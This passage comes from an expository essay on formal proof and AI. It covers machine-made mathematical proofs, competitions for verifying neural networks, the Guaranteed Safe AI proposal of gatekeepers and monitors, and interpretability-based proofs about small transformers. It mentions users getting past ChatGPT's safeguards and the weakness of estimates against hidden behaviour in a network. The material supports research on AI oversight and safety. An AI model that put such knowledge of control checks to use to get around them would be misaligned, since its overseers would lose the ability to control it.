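The social process has a mixed record as a source of confidence. In 1993, Nick Katz's questions as a referee exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Vladimir Voevodsky found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. According to Fukui, such errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Sometimes the process does not settle whether a proof is correct. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about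 sums of whole numbers, has a gap that no small change could repair. A journal published the claimed proof in 2021 after refereeing, but mathematicians in general have not accepted it.

The claim that unreadable proofs never enter a social process is false, since the volunteers who checked the Riemann proof took part in one. Fukui concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead. However, the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Fukui cannot say whether so many people would have lent their computers to an unknown author. Few will do so for each of 722 manuscripts, so much of the 1979 argument still holds for obscure results.

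DeMillo and Lipton add three more specific objections, about definitions, software and usefulness.

The argument about definitions uses Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to find a definition that excludes them. DeMillo and Lipton infer that for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. Lean's acceptance of the Riemann proof in the same month refutes this prediction. A failure can also help locate a mistake. Fukui found the gap in his magic-square argument because he could not prove one step in Lean, and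 anyone who tried to prove Euler's formula in Lean for every solid with flat faces would get stuck on the hollow cube.

DeMillo and Lipton say a reader must trust the AI system that produced the argument, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. But a reader need not trust the AI system's reasoning, because a working kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. They are right that one false lemma in a shared library could do great damage, a risk they call a "Single Point of Collapse", since anything follows from a contradiction. This risk does affect whether a proof justifies belief, and the best protection is again to recheck the exported proof, including the library results it uses, with several kernels.

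When they object that such a proof is useless, they grant that the definitions, the software and the proof are all perfect, and then ask "So what?" They consider an unreadable proof effectively useless because nobody can learn a new technique from it. By granting that the proof is perfect, they give up any objection to believing the theorem.

DeMillo and Lipton also underrate how useful it is to know that something is true without knowing why. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, one can test for primes without relying on chance. In a later version by Eric Bach, a number n is prime if it passes the test with every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 950,000 bases for a 300-digit number. There are faster ways to prove that a number is prime, but until November 2026 this one was guaranteed to work only if the hypothesis was true. The Riemann release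 covers the generalised hypothesis too, so people can now rely on the test without understanding why the hypothesis holds. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this objection and reply that nobody goes through mathematics systematically deleting such "ifs". That may be so, but deleting even one helps someone who needs the conclusion.

### What else mathematicians want from a proof

Other critics more openly object to the lack of understanding rather than to belief in the theorem. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the four colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof, and instead showed that people still wanted to understand. Yehuda Rav's imaginary oracle is always right, so his complaint about it cannot be that it is unreliable. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof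 of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas linking equations to highly symmetric functions. Wiles's proof developed those ideas, which now organise much of number theory.

Such proofs may not all contain an idea for people to find. *Truth Without Comprehension* cites a 2016 computer proof about colouring whole numbers, with a certificate of roughly 200 terabytes, and suggests that AI systems may produce proofs that nobody can shorten much. But a long first version is poor evidence that a proof can't be shortened much, as the much shorter rewrite of the Riemann proof shows.

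Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have what they call epistemic value, meaning that it is well suited to do what proofs do in mathematical practice. Correctness is not sufficient because a correct proof may establish something of no interest, or do so in a way that teaches nobody anything. Correctness is not necessary either. Henri Poincaré wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space sharing certain measurable features with a sphere must be a sphere, but the mistake led him to a famous counterexample and to the Poincaré conjecture. Several later mathematicians won Fields Medals for work on the conjecture.

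Weatherall and Wolfson say that an incorrect proof cannot justify anything by itself, so epistemic value as they define it is much broader than justification. A correct proof with little of this value can still be an excellent reason to believe a theorem.

They do make one claim about belief, that the whole process of looking for counterexamples and connections is what justifies a theorem. They add that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the proof, which is less true than it was. In 2020 Scholze asked volunteers to check a theorem of his that he was unsure about, and they finished verifying it in Lean in July 2022. The Riemann proof was also accepted as correct because it was formally verified.

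Philosophers on the other side tie ordinary proof to formal proof. Yacin Hamami describes and defends the view that a proof is rigorous only if mathematicians could routinely translate it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad holds that a mathematician who judges an ordinary proof correct is in effect judging that a formal derivation exists. If so, a referee can only estimate whether there is such a derivation, while a kernel can confirm it by checking the derivation itself.

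Critics reply that mathematicians rarely formalise their proofs, and that one ordinary proof can have many formal versions. These are reasonable objections to a theory of ordinary proofs, but they don't refute the claim that a formal derivation is enough to justify a theorem once people agree on what the formal statement means. Avigad also thinks that more than truth matters. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026), he warns that mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy if scientists and engineers stop relying on it to understand what they are doing.

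Understanding a proof can also strengthen the case for believing a theorem that has already been checked, because people who understand a proof can often repair it. Richard Taylor and Wiles fixed the gap in the Fermat argument about a year after Wiles announced the proof. Granville attributes such recoveries to a plan robust enough to survive the mistake. By contrast, once Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz "disproof", there was no argument left to repair.

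### What understanding added to the unit distance result

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, which relies on sums of two squares. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², a point well inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Eight are 8 steps away in one direction and 1 in the other, and the other eight are 7 and 4 steps away. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1.

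The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13. Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. Erdős used more of these primes as the grid grew. But larger products need larger grids, so the number of unit distances grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved this. The points of a grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The model's construction keeps the list of primes fixed and replaces these numbers with larger and larger number systems. In a suitable system, a single ordinary prime splits into many factors, and each factor increases the number of neighbours.

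For a number system of size f, the construction gives at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ unit distances, counting each pair twice, where A and B do not change as f grows. If A is greater than B, the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n to the power log A / log B, where n is the number of points and the exponent is more than 1. The difficulty is finding number systems that keep A above B however large they become.

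Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI (Alon and colleagues) checked the proof and wrote a companion paper with a shorter version. Terence Tao, quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), had observed that machine proofs can be completely correct and still lack "the penumbra of additional insight and understanding" that human work produces. The nine mathematicians supplied much of that insight and understanding for this proof.

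They simplified the argument. The model had used several primes and had to balance how many it used against the size of the number systems. After reading the model's argument, Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that one prime is enough. The companion paper works through an example with the prime 101.

They also connected the result to earlier work. Number theorists had already built number systems with stronger properties than the proof needs, and others had used those systems to design codes and pack spheres. Wood pointed out that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related ideas.

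Sawin then improved the result in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), sharpening every step and raising the exponent to 1.014. He had received the proof on a weekend and by Monday had decided to write his own paper, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*.

| Result | Power of n |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | 1 + c/log log n for a constant c, which approaches 1 as n grows |
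| OpenAI's model | More than 1, by an unstated amount |
| Alon and colleagues, with the prime 101 | About 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Upper limit, known since 1984 | 4/3 |

Understanding the method also showed where it is likely to stop working. One example is the related problem of finding the smallest possible number of different distances among n points. Sawin explained that each prime factor helps far less in this problem, while the disadvantage of using larger number systems stays about the same, so the method faces serious obstacles.

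Other mathematicians have taken the idea further. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) started from a plan to use large number systems in an existing construction for a different problem, about points and lines. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether mathematicians had learned something new from the disproof and answered with only a "moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than they had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

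In this case, reading the proof also gave people good grounds to believe it. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, was soon convinced. Lean versions followed, including one of 14,831 lines in *Beyond the Library* (2026). That version assumes two older theorems without proof, and its developers compared both statements with the original sources by hand.

The unit distance proof was much easier to follow than the largest machine proofs are likely to be. Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, called it a very "human" proof. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. The prose version of the Riemann proof that Alpöge held back is vastly longer.

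## What can be proved about a trained network, and what lies outside the proof?

A trained network is a fixed function, so people can prove theorems about it. The usual theorem is that for every input in a stated set, the output has a stated property. Verifier programs can now prove or refute many such statements about small networks within minutes. But people who rely on a network mostly want to know something broader, such as whether it will recognise pedestrians next winter, and better verifiers alone won't be enough to establish this.

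### Carrying bounds through the layers

The simple function that a network applies to its sums is often ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.3)

Suppose someone wants a proof that y is positive for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. In fact y is always 0.1 on this range, but a verifier has to establish that without trying every x. The simplest method carries an interval through the network:

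- x − 0.2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and so does ReLU(x − 0.2).
- x − 0.3 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and so does ReLU(x − 0.3).
- So y is at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

These bounds are correct, but they do not rule out a negative y. The lower bound combines the value of ReLU(x − 0.2) at x = 0.4 with the value of ReLU(x − 0.3) at x = 0.6, although x cannot equal both at once.

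Cutting the range into pieces reduces the problem. For x between 0.4 and 0.45, ReLU(x − 0.2) is at least 0.2 and ReLU(x − 0.3) is at most 0.15, so y is at least 0.05. The same bound on y holds for the other three pieces of that width, which proves that y is positive over the whole range. Two pieces would prove only that y ≥ 0. The number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four gives 1,024 boxes, and doing this for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image gives 4³⁰⁷², which is too many for any computer to check.

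A better method tracks how both units depend on x. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6, x − 0.2 and x − 0.3 are both positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. This proves that y = (x − 0.2) − (x − 0.3) = 0.1 exactly.

This is harder when a unit can switch between off and on. For x between 0.2 and 0.4, x − 0.3 runs from −0.1 to 0.1. A verifier can bound ReLU(x − 0.3) from above by the straight line (x − 0.2)/2, which rises from 0 at x = 0.2 to 0.1 at x = 0.4. So y is at least (x − 0.2) − (x − 0.2)/2, which is never negative on this range. Interval bounds would show only that y is at least −0.1. If the straight lines are still too loose, the verifier treats "unit off" and "unit on" as separate cases. With n such units there are up to 2ⁿ cases.

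Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verifiers still combine straight-line bounds with splitting into cases, and run on graphics processors. The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. One set of test problems comes from a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but more of its units can switch, making the same property harder to prove.

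### What verifiers can handle

The competition takes place every year, and researchers propose the networks and properties. Many of the 2026 problems also appeared the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, described them in detail. They range widely in size:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property to prove |
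|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone is stable within a region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice is right over ranges of five measurements |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Small sensor changes have small effects, or effects in the expected direction |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
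| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if pixels change, from one pixel to the whole image |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate does not carry over to networks in general, because the proposers choose problems with verifiers in mind. For example, the proposers of the vision transformers used only two or three layers because they knew transformers are hard to verify. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters.

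Much remains unproved even for small image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six with a method meant to make them provably robust. One of them labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.0%, the winning verifier could also prove that the label stays correct if each pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range, which most people would not notice. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the 2/255 network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3%. It ran out of time on 14% of the photographs, after 1,000 seconds each.

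A verifier's "proved" also deserves less confidence than Lean's acceptance of a proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program could check. Users therefore have to trust the whole verifier, not just a small kernel. Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect or unsupported answer for eight of the thirteen verifiers, including one for the winner. An entrant called Agate had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. If a verifier wrongly answers "proved" and no other entrant finds a counterexample, the mistake may go unnoticed. To guard against this, the organisers include problems whose answers they already know, and they hope eventually to require proofs.

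Many verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, and different machines or software can round differently. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on a particular chip.

### Why written software is easier

Engineers have proved far more ambitious properties of programs that people wrote, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, than of trained networks. Nora Ammann mentions in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that verified components like seL4 withstood repeated attacks by testers on real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter. But the work of proving grew steeply with the size of the program. AI is changing this, as the long Lean proofs of 2026 show.

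AI systems help less with proofs about a trained network's weights than with proofs about a program. A programmer divides a program into parts with stated jobs, so an AI system can prove that each part does its job and then combine the results. If it can't prove this for some part, it can rewrite that part. A trained network doesn't start with such parts, because training sets all the weights together, and rewriting a piece of the network by hand would usually spoil the behaviour that training produced. A proof about the network may therefore have to check an enormous number of cases, and there may be no shorter proof.

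AI can still improve the verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. But Vibecheck uses the same general methods as its rivals, so the number of cases it has to check grows in the same way.

The other advantage of written software is that its purpose is often easy to state exactly, as with sorting a list. People train networks to recognize pedestrians in photographs largely because nobody has a formula for whether a photograph shows one.

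### How a claim about a network differs from a theorem

Since the wanted property often has no agreed formal statement, researchers prove a substitute. The sentence classifier in the table includes a network that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases of a known question, convert them in the same way, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A person may ask the question in words that fall outside the box, and parts of the box may correspond to no sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

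The people who checked Lean's definition of the Riemann hypothesis already agreed on what the hypothesis was. There is no such agreement on what "recognises the question" means, so nobody can tell whether the box is the right one by inspecting it.

The inputs a network meets in use may also differ from those the proof covers. Kaulen's results concern 10,000 particular photographs and small changes to them, so they imply nothing about the next photograph a user takes. Some proofs cover only a tiny range, as in one set of problems where a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Inputs can also change because people react to the system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. After that change, neither an earlier safety record nor a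 proof that assumed the old driving style would be a good guide.

Many of the properties people care about most are effects in the world, which calculations on the weights alone cannot establish. To prove that a drone controller is stable, for example, researchers look for a function that assigns a number to each state of the drone. The number must be 0 at the target and fall at every step elsewhere, so that the drone has to settle at the target. Checking that the number falls requires a description of how the drone moves. In the competition problem, that description is another small neural network, trained to imitate a drone flying in two dimensions. A successful proof applies only to this imitation, so experiments are needed to find out whether a real drone in a gusty wind behaves similarly. Fetzer's point about programs and physical computers applies here too.

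Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, which stays true, a proof about a network applies only to the exact weights it covers. If the developer retrains the network, someone has to prove the property again.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the world into the proof. Their proposal has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
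- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* provides a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Where neither is possible, it may be an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computing time. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Ideally, society should decide together what risks to accept.

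Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a tank that must stay below 50 degrees. In its world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by between 1 and 3 degrees. The tank is at 40 degrees, and the system proposes to heat it for three minutes. Under the model, the temperature can reach at most 49, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a four-minute plan because the tank could reach 52, even though it might reach only 44. The model only needs a range that always contains the true rise, not an exact prediction. If a fault makes the heater add 5 degrees a minute, the approved plan takes the tank to 55, even though the proof is valid for the model, because the proof assumes a rise of at most 3 degrees a minute.

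Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models of the world, though bridge engineers relied on generous safety margins and materials testing as well as mathematics.

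Steve Omohundro, a co-author, explains how the scheme could work with a network too large to verify. The network proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. As with AI-written Lean proofs, people then don't need to trust the network.

### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted but declined to co-author it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds), he calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about" because even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, which supports his point. Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal,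 largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), but replies that the guarantees concern the world model, not the weights of large AI systems. That answers the objection, but it means nobody proves anything about the trained network, and the assurance depends entirely on the world model, the specification and the gatekeeper.

Hatfield-Dodds therefore says that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely or that a transistor would not fail.

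Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still be safe to rely on, if its ranges are wide enough to include what happens. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a cautious backup system if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find ranges wide enough to be true and narrow enough to prove anything useful. In the tank example, a model that allowed a rise of up to 20 degrees a minute would be much safer to believe, but the verifier would reject even one minute of heating. Whether useful ranges exist depends on the system. Engineers can measure a heater well, but nobody has comparable limits for how a person will respond to a conversation.

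He also says that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on an assumption about the world, and a monitor can detect when that assumption fails. His objection does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a conditional result.

Dickson accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé answers that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the paper's definition supports this. Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only over short periods. In response, Ammann proposes pairing a powerful controller with a simple backup. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could not, the backup takes over instead. The powerful controller then needs only short-term guarantees, provided someone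 has shown that the backup works from every state in which it might have to take over.

The dispute over DNA shows that what a proof establishes depends on the specification chosen. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should run only with proof that the result is safe. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA harmless to people would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. Software can check a list, but the hard question of whether the listed sequences are harmless is then left to the board, outside the proof.

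Dickson asks the more practical question of how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware, though people would have to trust that hardware too.

Ammann also says the proposal suits power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that supporters describe narrow, well-understood systems when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but point to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is necessary. This is the most damaging objection, because Dalrymple and colleagues worry most about general systems that talk to people. It is reasonable to reply that narrow uses could still protect critical infrastructure,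 but that is a smaller proposal than the original.

### What has come of it

The main test has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced a change of course because general AI systems had improved so fast that developing specialised ones for the programme no longer made sense.

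By May 2026, Ammann, now the programme's director, had set out the new plan. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI systems write formal models and proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and ARIA hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy grids. It is due to end in late 2027.

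Dickson had expected AI to help with proving but thought that modelling and specification would remain the hard parts. The new plan is consistent with that view. Ammann expects that as proving becomes easier, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people write and audit them. The programme's first target, verified software, is also the use of formal methods that Hatfield-Dodds favoured, though he denied that it could replace work on the safety of AI itself. A proof that a water company's control software has no exploitable bugs would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do through that software, whatever the AI system's weights were, but it would give no reason to trust the AI system's own answers.

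## Can an understanding of a network be turned into a guarantee?

Researchers have worked out how some very small networks do their tasks, then used that knowledge to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy with far less work than checking every input. But the shorter proofs guarantee less, because a proof has to assume the worst about every part of the network that nobody has explained. In larger networks, these worst-case assumptions compound until the proof guarantees nothing useful. One research group has therefore turned from proofs to estimates that people can revise. The estimates are usually closer to the truth, but they give less protection if someone has hidden something in the network.

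### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN mostly prove that a network's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aims instead to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. The researchers trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had only one layer and started from different random weights. On average, they answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

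Gross and colleagues first studied how one of the networks works. A transformer layer gives each number in the input a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the four numbers in those proportions. Researchers call these shares attention. The network finds the largest number in two steps:

- It pays more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4.
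- It copies the numbers it attends to. Attention to 20, for example, mostly raises the output score for the answer "20".

If the input is 10, 20, 19, 5, then 20 gets about 77% of the attention, 19 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none. Copying then makes 20 the answer.

This account is not exact. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, though all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers slightly affects attention, and the last number has a small direct effect on the answer. When Gross and colleagues switched off the effect of order on attention, average accuracy rose only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

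Researchers often test an explanation by removing whatever it leaves out and seeing whether the network still works. In a proof, they must instead set the unexplained parts to the values that would do the most damage, and count an input as correct only if the network would still get it right.

### What the proofs cost

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from the network's weights, and the argument shows that for any network of this design, the number never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They built 102 kinds of proof and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives average results for four of these kinds.

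| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

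The cubic proof uses the fact that the network mixes information in proportion to attention. In the input 12, 50, 30, 7, for example, 12 and 30 may both pull the network away from the right answer, 50, but a mixture of the two can't pull harder than two copies of whichever is worse. So if the network is right on inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 30, 50, 30, 7, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other. The work grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power, and the program can reuse many intermediate results. The bound falls to 95.3%, mainly because the proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

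The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by grouping some of them. For each pair of largest and last numbers, it groups all other numbers that are well below the largest and assumes that the network copies them in the most damaging way found in the group. If the explanation is right, this assumption should weaken the guarantee only slightly, because numbers well below the largest get very little attention.

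The averaging trick deals with the same fault that weakens interval bounds. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to a score for some values of a number and subtracts 10 for others, while a second part does the opposite, so the total is always 0. A program that finds the minimum of each part separately and adds them gets −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Doing this well requires knowing which parts vary with which numbers. Without the trick, the bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of work.

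A bound of 70.2% means that the proof could not rule out a mistake on the other 29.8% of inputs, though the network gets nearly all of them right. Testing is a better way to find out only how accurate this network is. On 1,000 random inputs it would make about one mistake, which is strong statistical evidence that its accuracy is above 99%. The proof experiment matters more for what it shows about the connection between proof and understanding, and because tests like this can't measure much rarer failures.

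### Why shorter proofs need more understanding

A short proof skips cases, which is safe only if some fact about the network makes them unnecessary. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained. They suppose that the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right, then count the quantities someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ quantities, which are the scores of 64 possible answers on each of 2²⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³.

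The researchers also could not shorten the proofs where they did not understand the network. They knew that the network copies the numbers it attends to, but not how its weights do this efficiently, so in every proof they had to multiply out the matrices (tables of weights) involved in copying.

A more faithful explanation also gave a better bound for the same amount of work. According to the explanation, a number's attention score depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. If this were exactly true, a single pattern would account for the whole 64-by-64 table of scores. In the trained networks, this pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varies. The higher the ratio, the higher the accuracy the short proofs could establish. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in this ratio account for 41% of the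 variation in the bound.

This makes a compact proof a useful test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for any explanation of a network's internal mechanism, because the tightness of the bound reflects the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity. Users don't have to trust the person who came up with the explanation, because a mistaken explanation may lead to a weak bound but not a false one. The mathematical argument holds for every network of the same design. A weak bound may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof uses it poorly, as the version without the averaging trick does.

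### How small errors lead to empty guarantees

The network calculates its table of attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated out the strongest patterns in each matrix, which they could handle exactly, and had to bound the effect of what was left. The leftovers look like random noise. For one network, this is how far apart they could push two scores in the same row of the table, according to different calculations:

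| Calculation | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the leftover matrices and look at the result | Under 2 |
| Best shortcut that avoids multiplying all four | 5.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch its input, and multiply these four figures | 43 |
| Do the same with a cheaper measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. The true leftover is therefore too small to make the network pay more attention to 19 than to 20. A bound of 43 would not rule out the network confusing numbers that are 6 apart. A bound of 2,732 is several times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63, so it can't rule out that noise determines every result.

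The bounds grow because multiplying the four figures assumes that each matrix has the worst possible effect on the output of the one before. This can greatly weaken a whole proof. Gross and colleagues tried two ways to bound the leftover from the last number's direct effect on the answer. One led to a proof of 63.3% accuracy and the other to 0.0003%, with about the same number of operations.

This problem gets worse in deeper networks. In the table, multiplying the four stretching figures overstates the true difference by a factor of more than 20. If five successive stages of a larger network each overstated the error by a factor of 20, the final bound would be 3.2 million times too large.

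In practice, errors often cancel. The sum of 100 errors, each +1 or −1 at random, is typically about 10 away from zero, but in the worst case it is 100 away. A proof can use a figure near 10 only if it shows that the errors largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short, understandable reason why they do.

### Proofs about larger networks

People wrote the early compact proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, describes a way to generate them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few features at a time. The proof compares this description with the real network, layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the largest factor by which that layer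 could amplify it, then adds the new error. If each of ten layers could triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 might grow to about 590.

The method gives a useful bound for a single block within a layer, but not yet for a whole language model, even a small one that writes simple stories. Much of the error for the single block arises when several features affect the same unit at once, so the researchers trained the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps. This raised the strongest feature's average share of the activity at each unit from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the network almost as well. The result suggests that researchers can look for explanations that are easier to use in proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also mentions earlier work on networks trained to do a kind of algebra, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

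Other researchers have tried to prove that an explanation matches the network, without proving that the network does its job well. A common explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by holding the rest of the network at fixed values and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. The outputs may still differ on other inputs.

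In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a circuit and the full network the same input, and use a verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount over a whole range of inputs. Instead of fixing the values outside the circuit, they can also let them vary over everything the network could produce on such a range. In experiments on small image classifiers, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that the usual sampling methods had found.

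People generally find smaller circuits easier to understand, so Hadad and colleagues also want to prove that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. They illustrate four versions of this requirement with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

- Part 1 outputs x₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 output x₁.
- Parts 4 and 5 output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
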